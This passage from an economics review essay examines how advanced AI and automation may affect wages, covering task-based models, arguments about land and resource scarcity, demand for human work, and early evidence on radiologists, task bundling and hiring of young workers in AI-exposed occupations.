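Restrepo also proves that total wages, and therefore average pay, never fall below their level in an economy without AGI. In his proof, a small group of workers moves to a zone without AGI. If they could produce more there than they earn outside, moving them would increase total output. But competitive markets already make total output as large as it can be, so the workers must already earn at least as much as they could produce in the zone. In the example, people could make half a report an hour on their own, and they earn 0.83 reports an hour by working alongside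 the machines. If the machines were equally good at letters and analyses, people would earn exactly half a report an hour.

This result holds for workers as a group, but some can still lose badly. Suppose half the workers can only write letters, the other half can only make analyses, and every worker earned half a report an hour before the machines arrived. Once machines are plentiful, letter writers earn 0.83 reports an hour and analysts earn 0.17, because a machine makes an analysis in 36 seconds. Average pay is still half a report an hour, but analysts earn two-thirds less than before.

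The comparison is also with an economy that has no compute at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, object that some work is already automated, and that workers might not gain from going from there to full automation. In Restrepo's own model, workers earn a premium while only they can do some bottleneck task, and they lose it when machines take over the last such task. Their pay could therefore fall far below today's level and still be higher than it would have been without compute. Wages change gradually if compute is the main limit on automation, but they can drop suddenly if the main limit is the need for new algorithms.

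Thompson and colleagues question two other assumptions. Restrepo assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add to output, but the owners of AI might gain enough political power to change that. He also assumes that compute keeps growing, but the computing power a dollar buys in ordinary processors rose by only 8% a year in 2008–2013, down from 48% a year in 1994–2004. If compute grows slowly, the economy could take decades to reach Restrepo's end state, and pay during those decades would matter more than pay at the end. The rapid fall in the cost of AI since 2023 makes such a slow transition less likely for tasks that today's models can do, but it is weak evidence about tasks they can't do.

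### Horses, land and energy

Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors replaced. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows that earlier inventions had been good for horses. A horse could pull about fifty times as much along a canal as on a road, yet demand for horses stayed strong because people shipped far more goods. Railways cut daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to 1 in about three years. But the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, partly because someone had to carry goods to and from the stations. Tractors and motor vehicles then replaced horses in nearly all their work, and by 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85%.

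Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. In the essay's example, a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. In the time each takes to plow an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse should plow and free the tractor to haul. But if those 10 ton-miles earn the farmer less than the horse costs to keep for a day, he is better off without the horse.

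Tabarrok argues that people are in a better position than horses were because AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute would beat people by the same ratio at every task. Brian Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, similarly says that comparing people to horses assumes perfect substitution. This defense is too weak on its own. The tractor in the LessWrong example is five times better than the horse at plowing and ten times better at hauling, so it isn't a perfect substitute either, but it can still replace the horse.

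Tabarrok's other reasons are stronger. People can use new technology, whereas horses could not drive tractors. People also own the machines and can spend the income on one another's services. Unlike horses, which had no say when a farmer wanted their pasture for something else, people can own land and vote for laws that protect them. They can also trade with each other, so in principle those with nothing to sell to the owners of machines could go on feeding and housing one another as they do now.

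However, they would need land and energy to do it, and Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if the zone without AGI has to compete with machines for such resources. Suppose an hour of human work requires a workspace that rents for 0.1 reports. Without machines, a person makes half a report and keeps 0.4 after rent. With machines, the same person earns 0.83, but the owners of machines want the space too and bid the rent up to 0.6. The person now keeps 0.23 and can't do better by working without machines, because half a report no longer covers the rent.

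Someone who owns the workspace, however, has the full 0.83, up from half a report before. Similarly, Restrepo argues that even if wages fall, the economy's total income from labor, land and other scarce resources still rises. The danger is greatest for people who have only their labor and must rent or buy everything else.

So a person can earn less than they would in a world without machines simply because they have the wrong skill, as the analysts did. Average pay can fall below that level only if something other than labor and compute is scarce, or if employers can pay less than the work is worth. In a review of research on full automation, Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are and which kinds of technology improve.

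Barnett estimates a 1-in-3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2-in-3 chance within 100. His argument uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labor, equipment and a fixed amount of land. If land accounts for 10% of the cost of production, a thousandfold increase in equipment and workers, counting AI as workers, halves the wage. Technology that doubles what the same resources produce would cancel the loss. Barnett expects technology to improve fast enough to offset the downward pressure on wages for many years, but not forever, because improvement has physical limits.

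Those limits are a reason to worry about the distant future, but the risk over the next 20 years depends more on whether factories, roads and power lines can keep up with the number of AI workers. AI would also remove a floor under wages. In an economy of people, if workers can't afford to eat, there are eventually fewer of them and pay recovers. Machines that need less energy than people can keep working at wages too low for people to live on.

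Smith agrees that competition for energy and land is the real danger. He cites the Colorado River, where farm businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short, and a famine in India in the late 1800s that cash crops probably made worse. He favors some legal limit on the resources data centers can use, and thinks most governments would act before people starved. Newman replies that Smith is now making a political prediction that society will protect people, rather than an economic argument that they will always find work. The Indian famine shows that such a prediction can fail when the people at risk have little power.

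People with low wages can still live well if they have enough other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also receive income from investments and other sources. The three run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their conclusion also depends on people having such income, which many now lack.

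### Demand for work done by people

Restrepo's limit on pay assumes that enough compute can replace any worker, so it does not apply where customers want a person. Thompson and colleagues point out that a machine can't take over an athlete's work, because spectators pay partly to watch a human struggle. Pay for such work could rise with customers' incomes, which would make Smith's $2,000 doctor's appointment possible.

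The economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), shows that even a mild preference for human work could have a large effect. His example describes the satisfaction people get from machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

**satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)**

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, but each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, so its price falls. If labor (L) stays at 1 while capital (K) rises from 1 to 5 to 10, the share of spending that goes to people rises from 9% to 52% to 99%. The share rises because people end up with so many machine-made goods that they would rather buy a human service, such as a concert, than more of them.

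Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that everyone would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. In the United States, the arts, entertainment and recreation sector now accounts for 1.1% of national income, and wages in that sector account for less than 0.6%. Human services also take up customers' time, which they might prefer to spend on better machine-made entertainment. He concludes that demand for human work will probably slow the decline of the labor share without stopping it. Pay could still rise even as labor's share of income falls.

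The economist Alex Imas, Trammell's fellow guest in Patel's interview, is more hopeful. He expects demand for what he calls relational work, in which a person's involvement is part of what the customer buys. Such work could be one part of a job, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis after machines have done everything else. In MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

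One company's decision is weak evidence, since customers may have disliked slow or impersonal service. Imas also described an experiment in which people could spend real money on an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, while the price of the AI-made one stayed the same. Buyers seem to have been paying for a connection with the artist, which they no longer felt when hundreds of others had the same print. If that holds more widely, customers will pay extra for work that people do for a few customers at a time, such as teaching, nursing or cutting hair. Imas says economists don't yet have the data to tell how many jobs this premium could support.

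## When automating part of the work raises wages and when it lowers them

Restrepo's limit on wages applies once machines can do every kind of valuable work. Until then, machines do some tasks and only people can do the rest, and automating one more task can raise or lower the average wage. A machine that outperforms people by a wide margin is often better for wages than one that barely beats them.

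### Displacement and productivity

Economists usually study this with a model that Acemoglu and Restrepo published in 2018. In the model, production is a collection of tasks, and each task goes to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it must compete for the remaining tasks, which lowers wages (the displacement effect). But production also becomes cheaper, so people can buy more of everything, including the output of the remaining human tasks, which raises wages (the productivity effect). New tasks that only people can do also raise the demand for labor.

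*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that we cannot predict what will happen to wages from a machine's productivity alone. Suppose a country's output takes 100 tasks, buyers always spend the same amount on each, and the number of machines is fixed. Machines do 40 of the tasks and people do 60, so workers receive 60% of all income.

When machines now take over one more task, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 59%, which would lower the wage by 1.7% if output stayed the same. But output grows because the machine does the task for less than labor costs. If it costs half as much, the same spending buys twice as much of the task. Doubling one task in 100 raises total output by about 0.7%, so the wage falls by 1.0% overall. If the machine costs only a tenth as much as labor, output rises by 2.3% and the wage rises by 0.6%.

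In symbols, let I be the share of tasks that machines do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. Output Y and the wage w are then:

**Y = (K/I)ᴵ × (L/(1 − I))¹⁻ᴵ**

**w = (1 − I) × Y/L**

Let w/r be the cost of labor relative to the cost of a machine for the same work. As I rises, the logarithm of output grows at the rate ln(w/r), and the logarithm of workers' share falls at the rate 1/(1 − I). So for each extra percentage point of tasks that machines take over:

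**percentage change in the wage ≈ ln(w/r) − 1/(1 − I)**

When 40% of tasks are automated, automating one more raises the wage only if the machine costs less than about 19% of what labor costs. When 70% are automated, the machine must cost less than about 4%. The limit is lower because workers lose a larger part of their remaining tasks, while the productivity gain from automating a single task is no larger. Losing one of 60 tasks cuts workers' share of income by 1.7%, and losing one of 30 cuts it by 3.3%.

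As machines take on more tasks, a fixed number of them also has to cover more work, so each machine becomes more valuable. Suppose there are ten machines per worker, and a machine matches a person at any task it can do. Machine work then costs 7% as much as human work when machines do 40 of the 100 tasks, and 23% as much when they do 70. The wage rises until machines do about 54 tasks, and then it falls.

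### What more capital changes

If investors build enough new machines to stop the price of machine work from rising, owners earn the same on each machine as before, so under competition the whole saving from automation goes to workers. Halving the cost of one task in 100 saves about 0.7% of total costs. Because labor accounts for 60% of costs, the wage can rise by about 1.2%. In general, the change in the wage is ln(w/r) divided by 1 − I, which is positive whenever the machine is cheaper than labor.

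The table shows the change in the average wage when machines take over one more task in 100.

| Machine's cost relative to labor | 40 tasks automated, fixed capital | 40 tasks automated, growing capital | 70 tasks automated, fixed capital | 70 tasks automated, growing capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.6% | +0.2% | −3.2% | +0.4% |
| 50% | −1.0% | +1.2% | −2.6% | +2.3% |
| 10% | +0.6% | +3.8% | −1.0% | +7.7% |
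| 2% | +2.2% | +6.5% | +0.6% | +13.0% |

Real economies fall somewhere between fixed and freely growing capital. In the first months after a new AI model appears, companies can use it for many more tasks but can build few data centers, power lines or factories. Over a decade, they can build many more of them.

Even when the wage rises, workers' share of income falls because machines do a larger share of the tasks. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) reaches the same result with the Acemoglu–Restrepo model. The wage is also an average, so it can hide losses like those of the analysts in the office example, and it doesn't account for time spent unemployed.

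### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for machines that replace workers but hardly raise productivity. Supermarket self-checkouts and automated telephone menus are common examples. In the first row of the table, a machine costs 90% as much as labor, so a firm will adopt it to save 10%. With fixed capital, though, the average wage falls by 1.6%, almost the full displacement effect. The firm has no reason to consider this loss, because nearly all of it falls on workers elsewhere.

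AI could be so-so automation in some uses and not in others. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth about $600 each. If AI could deliver an acceptable project for $540, including failed attempts and checking, clients would switch to it but save only $60. If it cost $12, they would have $588 left to spend on other things. Either system would displace the freelancer, but only the cheaper one would do much to raise demand for other people's work.

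For any given task, workers as a group are better off with a much better machine than with a slightly better one. But better machines usually take over more tasks. As they do, automating the next task must bring a larger productivity gain to raise wages.

### New tasks and the historical record

Most of the evidence on new tasks is about the past. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2024) compared job titles in US census records and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. New work can more than replace the work that machines take over. In the 100-task example, adding human tasks restores some of the income share that workers lost to automation.

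New tasks have not always made up for the labor demand lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2019 that automation reduced US labor demand by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks raised it by about the same amount. Between 1987 and 2017, the loss from automation grew to 0.7% a year and the gain from new tasks shrank to 0.35%. They inferred both effects from changes in industries' labor shares rather than by counting tasks, so other causes of those changes could affect the figures.

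Acemoglu and Restrepo studied industrial robots by comparing places that were more and less exposed to them. They found that one more robot per thousand US workers reduced wages by 0.42% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, as summarized in *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026). Comparing places is a good way to detect displacement, but it cannot directly measure gains that reach the whole country, such as cheaper cars, so they needed a model to allow for those.

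Automation also contributed to wage inequality. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to falling relative pay among groups who did routine work in rapidly automating industries. Average wages grew over the same period, but the gains from automation did not make up for the losses of the people it displaced most.

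All of this evidence concerns machines that follow fixed rules or repeat set movements. New tasks helped workers because people were better at them than the machines of the time, and an AI that learns new work as quickly as people would remove that advantage. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, add that new jobs largely recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for a chatbot is a new job, but it consists of deciding what to ask for, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines can already do each of these steps, the new job needn't go to a person.

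### A threshold and a race

Korinek and Suh model the whole path to AGI. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume automation moves steadily from simple tasks to complex ones. They also assume that tasks are complements, meaning that doing much more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another.

If capital is fixed, the wage first rises and then falls as machines take over more tasks. It stops falling at a threshold that depends only on the amount of capital per worker:

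**threshold share of tasks = (K/L) ÷ (1 + K/L)**

With ten machines per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. From that point on, machines can do so many tasks that labor is no longer scarcer than capital. An hour of work then earns only what a machine earns for doing the same thing, as in Restrepo's model. Here, that equals what people would earn with no automation at all.

Wages can fall very suddenly as automation increases. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker and tasks that are strong complements, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of the tasks. Once machines do about 83%, wages fall by about 85%. Rising wages are therefore not proof that further automation is safe for workers.

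Capital doesn't stay fixed, however. Automation makes machines more profitable, so people invest in more of them, and this makes labor scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. If some tasks always remain for people, their parameter values give the following long-run results:

| Share of the remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
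|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

The growth rates in the middle rows are so high because Korinek and Suh assume that capital can produce half its own value in output every year without any labor, so the rates are not forecasts. The pattern is more informative, because it shows that faster automation raises wage growth only up to the point where capital can't accumulate fast enough to match it.

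Their simulations show the same race. If automation continues at 1% of the remaining tasks a year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages grow almost as fast. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, AI rapidly automates many tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse there too, but begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated.

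A shortage of natural resources makes it harder for wages to keep rising as work is automated. When Korinek and Suh give land or minerals a 10% share of production, wages peak after about ten years even if automation stays at 1% a year, and labor stops being scarce after 25 years. Society could also choose to keep some tasks for people, such as those of judges and priests. If it keeps enough of them, wages can continue to grow even after machines can do every task.

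### A hump in wages

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, object to treating all tasks alike because AI is getting cheaper much faster than robots, buildings or vehicles. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, where people can work remotely, and a physical sector, where someone or something has to be present. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical even though they take a lot of thought. AI can replace people only in the intelligence sector, and the people it displaces move to physical work.

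This movement has two effects on pay. Cheaper intelligence makes physical work more productive, which pushes pay up, for example when better diagnoses let a nurse treat more patients. But more people now share the same buildings and equipment, which pushes pay down. In Penn Today, Marinescu compares this to having more and more drivers for the same number of cars.

In the baseline simulation, which holds AI and physical capital fixed, wages first rise and then fall. They begin to fall when about 37% of intelligence tasks are automated, according to Briefly's *AI pay gains could peak soon*, which reposts part of a Business Insider interview with Marinescu. Solving the model with the published baseline values puts the peak nearer 30%, but the wage at 37% is less than half a percent below that peak. The peak wage is about a third higher than the wage with no automation, and the wage with full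 automation of intelligence tasks is about a fifth lower than the peak.

Kording and Marinescu estimate that computers had already automated roughly 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018. They base this on the fall in the routine share of cognitive jobs, from 49% in the late 1970s and the 1980s to 35%. On the baseline curve, the wage at 14% is about 2% below its peak, so most of the wage gain would already have happened.

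Neither 30% nor 37% is a forecast, though. Kording and Marinescu could not estimate the physical sector's weight in total output or equipment's weight within that sector, so they chose values that make wages rise and then fall as automation increases. When they raise the physical sector's weight from 0.20 to 0.35, wages rise all the way to full automation.

Letting the amount of AI grow also removes the hump in wages. If it doubles every six months while machines take over all intelligence tasks in five years, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly but still don't fall. Doubling physical capital in the baseline makes wages rise faster at first and reach a higher peak, so Kording and Marinescu favor subsidizing investment in places where people work in person.

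In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls, so a falling share is a warning sign. They cite a study by Hampole and colleagues, which found that the share of workers in some physical jobs, such as preparing food, had if anything declined, because firms that did not use AI grew more slowly. By this test, automation should still have been raising wages when Kording and Marinescu wrote.

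### Whether a lower labor share raises wages

Autor and Kausik (2026) are more hopeful about today's economies in *Resolving the automation paradox*. The average wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labor share, so if automation lowers the labor share by 1% but raises output per hour by 3%, the wage rises by about 2%. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling both labor and capital doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. If the actual share is above this level, automation that lowers it will raise wages.

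They then estimate whether twelve industrialized countries are above or below this level, using US data for 1954–2019 and data for Japan and ten European countries from 1995. They find that a lower labor share would raise the average wage in all twelve. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share would raise the average wage by 2.4%. They also attribute about 16% of US real wage growth since 1954 to the falling labor share.

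The proof is sound, but the estimate depends on the units in which they measure capital. Their estimate of the US elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labor when relative prices change, is 0.92. If it were exactly 1, their formula for the effect of a 1% fall in the labor share would simplify to:

**percentage change in the wage = labor share × ln(capital per hour of work) − 1**

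A labor share of 62% and $180 of capital per hour of work give roughly the published result. But the logarithm of capital per hour depends on the unit, so measuring it as 0.18 thousand dollars instead of 180 dollars gives a different value.

| Unit for capital | Capital per hour of work | Estimated change in the wage |
|---|---|---|
| Cents | 18,000 | +5.1% |
| Dollars | 180 | +2.2% |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.18 | −2.1% |

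The full formula also includes a correction because the elasticity isn't exactly 1. Changing the unit would change the estimate behind this correction, but the estimate would have to be about a hundred times larger to make the last result positive.

In the 100-task example, automation raised the wage if ln(w/r) was greater than 1/(1 − I), where 1 − I was the labor share. Autor and Kausik's condition is the same, except that capital per hour replaces w/r. The ratio w/r has no units because it compares the cost of the same work done in two ways, but capital per hour is in dollars and doesn't show how much human work a dollar of equipment can replace. Using it in this formula amounts to assuming that one dollar of capital can do the work of one hour of labor, and nothing in the data supports choosing one dollar over a cent or a thousand dollars.

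The estimates for the twelve countries and the 16% figure, which rely on the same formula, are therefore not good evidence that more automation would raise wages today. The proof that wages can rise while the labor share falls still stands. A better test would measure the cost of doing the same tasks with machines and with people.

### Capital, substitution and competition

If capital is held fixed, Korinek and Suh's starting values imply the opposite of Autor and Kausik's result. Korinek and Suh start with machines doing 61% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor, values they chose partly to match a labor share of 66%. With that much capital, wages would peak when machines do about 58% of tasks, so the economy would already be slightly past the peak. Automating one more task in 100 would lower the wage by about 0.7%. Wages rise in their slow-automation simulation only because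 capital keeps growing.

Capital also explains most of the apparent conflict between their results and the hump. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, capital never grows, so there is no race. Once AI grows in their model, wages can keep rising even as intelligence tasks become fully automated, because physical work still needs people. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios with full automation, people have no tasks left, so wages collapse however much people invest.

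*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an economy in which households save and firms invest in both ordinary and AI capital. In this model, AI lowers wages only if it replaces labor far more easily than standard estimates suggest. This result is reassuring about gradual change, but those estimates come largely from older machines. An AI agent that can take over most of an office job may replace a worker much more easily than a machine tool or a spreadsheet did.

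Easier substitution can lower wages or raise them, depending on what replaces what. In Kording and Marinescu's model, if online services can easily replace goods and services that need a physical presence, wages fall further late in automation because displaced workers depend on demand for those goods and services. After full automation, however, this easy replacement lets wages keep growing with AI. Without it, a fixed amount of physical capital eventually limits their growth. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which considers substitution between tasks in general, wages stagnate when tasks are strong complements because the productivity and displacement effects eventually cancel out. When tasks replace each other easily, automation can stop short of taking over all the work, and wages keep growing.

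Workers also need competition among firms to benefit from the productivity effect. Autor and Kausik say that their result does not hold if the labor share falls because firms gain market power. In the 100-task example with fixed capital, a machine that costs a tenth as much as labor raises the wage by 0.6%. If sellers kept the entire gain as extra profit, the wage would fall by 1.7%.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models how even highly competitive firms can replace more workers than is good for the firms themselves. Each firm automates partly to take customers from its rivals. When all of them do it, none gains market share, but together they have automated more than is efficient, and the loss of workers' spending reduces demand for everyone's products. Better AI makes this worse because it increases the market share each firm hopes to win. The extra productivity could still leave society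 better off overall.

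## What has happened to jobs and pay so far

Models of automation can predict either rising or falling wages, but since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, economists have been able to measure AI's effects on jobs and pay. Most people whose tasks AI can do still have their jobs. But employers now hire fewer young people for such work, and pay for it may be falling behind pay for other work.

### Radiology after Hinton's forecast

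In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals can't find enough radiologists. Chicago Booth Review reports that the American College of Radiology calls the shortage a crisis and that some hospitals and imaging centers have backlogs of more than a month. Notes on a talk at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance describe radiology as one of the highest-paid medical specialties, with record hiring.

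Hinton was more accurate about the technology. The college lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, including tools that spot possible tumors, flag urgent scans and help draft reports. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI cut reading work by 44% without making screening less safe.

But reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also check what they see against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain it to others and sign the report. Suppose reading takes half of their working time. Cutting reading time by 44% would then save 22% of their total time, and a clinic would need 28% more patients to keep all its radiologists busy. If radiologists only read scans, it would need 79% more. A clinic with a month's backlog already has some of those patients, and doctors may order more scans if scans become cheaper or faster.

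An aging population also needs more scans, so the shortage is not evidence that AI created work for radiologists. The shortage might be even worse without AI. But the case shows that demand can grow fast enough to keep people in work even when machines save them a lot of time.

### Jobs that are hard to take apart

The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu make a general argument from cases like this in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026). Their paper *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* argues that employers and customers pay for whole jobs, so the cost of separating a task from the rest of the job is what matters. They call a job a weak bundle if this cost is low and a strong bundle if it is high.

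*The task is not the job*, Garicano's essay in Silicon Continent, explains why separating one task from the rest of a job can be expensive. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance which task a customer will need. A call about a small billing error may reveal a much harder problem, and passing customers back and forth between AI and people is slow. Doing one task can also make a person better at another. For example, a radiologist who has talked to the patient may read the scan more accurately. Finally, if an AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it is hard to tell whose mistake caused a failure. Banks, regulators and clients want to hold someone responsible, and they can't sue or fire an AI.

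An example shows how strong such a bundle is. Suppose a person can handle a customer's call for $10 and an AI can handle it for $1. If the AI fails, a person has to take over, which costs $10 plus $5 for repeating the explanation. Trying the AI first is cheaper only if it fails on fewer than 60% of calls. If failures also annoy customers, raising the extra cost from $5 to $20, the limit falls to 30%.

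A bundle can therefore be strong this year and weak the next, because better AI fails less often. Wu studied a customer service firm in Hangzhou, China, that had used its own AI model for two years. The firm still needed people to notice what customers weren't saying and to avoid exchanges that might end up on social media. It needed them because of the limits of its AI, which a later model may not share.

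The need for a responsible person may last longer, since ending it would also require courts and licensing bodies to change. But this need protects the occupation more than the number of people in it. If writing a report takes ten minutes and checking and signing an AI's draft takes two, one person can take responsibility for five times as many reports.

Two older cases show what happens when part of a job is easy to automate. Online booking took over most of what travel agents did, and there are now over 60% fewer of them than at the peak during the dot-com boom. The agents who remained moved to planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in a 2013 study that accountants and auditors had a 94% chance of being automated. The United States now has 1.6 million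 of them, and official statisticians project that their number will grow by 5% by 2034, while the number of clerks who record transactions and reconcile accounts will fall by 6%.

A strong bundle of tasks may also protect only senior people. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that the top job can survive while employers eliminate the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. For example, a law partner who once gave research to a junior lawyer can give it to an AI instead, which leaves the partner's job as safe as before but eliminates the junior's.

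### Simple tasks and expert tasks

Automation also affects who can do the work that remains. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two clerical jobs that seemed likely to disappear when offices bought computers. For accounting clerks, software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them with the difficult problems. Fewer people could do that work, and pay rose. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking, which many more people could do, so pay fell.

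The first two columns below are Autor and Thompson's figures, and the third multiplies them together.

| Occupation | Change in wage | Change in employment | Change in total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% | −5% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% | +139% |

Easier entry probably explains only part of the rise in the number of inventory clerks. Employers would hardly want almost three times as many clerks just because each cost 13% less, so the growth of warehouses and online retail must have mattered too. Part of the 39% increase in accounting clerks' pay came from less expert clerks leaving the occupation, which raises the average even if nobody's pay changes, so a typical clerk didn't necessarily get a raise of that size.

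Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured expertise by how specialized the words in each task's description were. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a large change, its wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall. When an occupation simply lost tasks, wages and employment both fell.

Whether a task counts as expert work depends on the job. Proofreading is a simple task for a professor but expert work for an editorial assistant, so an AI proofreader could make the professor's time more valuable and the assistant's skill less valuable. A single score for how much of a job AI can do doesn't capture this difference.

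### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers can rarely see whether a firm used AI instead of hiring someone. Most therefore compare occupations by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up. Programmers and customer service workers are highly exposed, and construction workers are not.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide loss of jobs in records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and even employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

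Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The exposed occupations had 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the other occupations, a gap of 19%. In July 2025, the gap was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, so a general decline in those occupations can't easily explain it.

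Employers created the gap by hiring less. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in other jobs. Many firms appear to have kept their existing staff and opened fewer positions for beginners, which could leave them with fewer trained people later.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's classification of requests to Claude to separate automation, where users hand over a task, from augmentation, where they work on it with the AI. In occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. More augmenting use was not associated with a similar slowdown, and for workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with employment growth about 2 points higher. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why a general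 hiring slowdown would match how people use Claude.

### Other explanations for the gap

Occupations more exposed to AI also differ from others in many other ways. They employ more graduates, allow more remote work and may react differently to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore adjusted for each difference when estimating how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

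| What the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All of these together | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education reduces the gap the most, cutting it in half. The final figure of 8.0 is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This smaller figure is the better estimate if graduates' prospects worsened for a reason other than AI, such as lost learning during the pandemic. But if AI is especially good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is better. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, partly because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

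The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. By November 2022, the decline had roughly reversed the earlier rise. If nothing else had changed, it should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

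The end of the pandemic boom therefore can't explain the whole gap, but AI probably can't either, since it could do relatively little in 2022. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a review by three Stanford researchers, cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates rose in March 2022 but before ChatGPT existed. In a version of the payroll study with additional controls, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. By then many more firms were using much better AI, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

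The size of the gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in ADP's data, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey whose estimate is also consistent with no gap. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that most of the discrepancy is in education, health care and public administration, and that part of it comes from changes in how the survey weights people. The 19% figure is therefore a good measure of what happened at the firms in ADP's data, but it may be much too high for the country.

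### Unemployment among new graduates

If exposed employers hire fewer young people, unemployment among new graduates might rise. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks for this rise in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It covers 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who had left school, in June, July and August 2026. Most graduates look for their first job in summer, when their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

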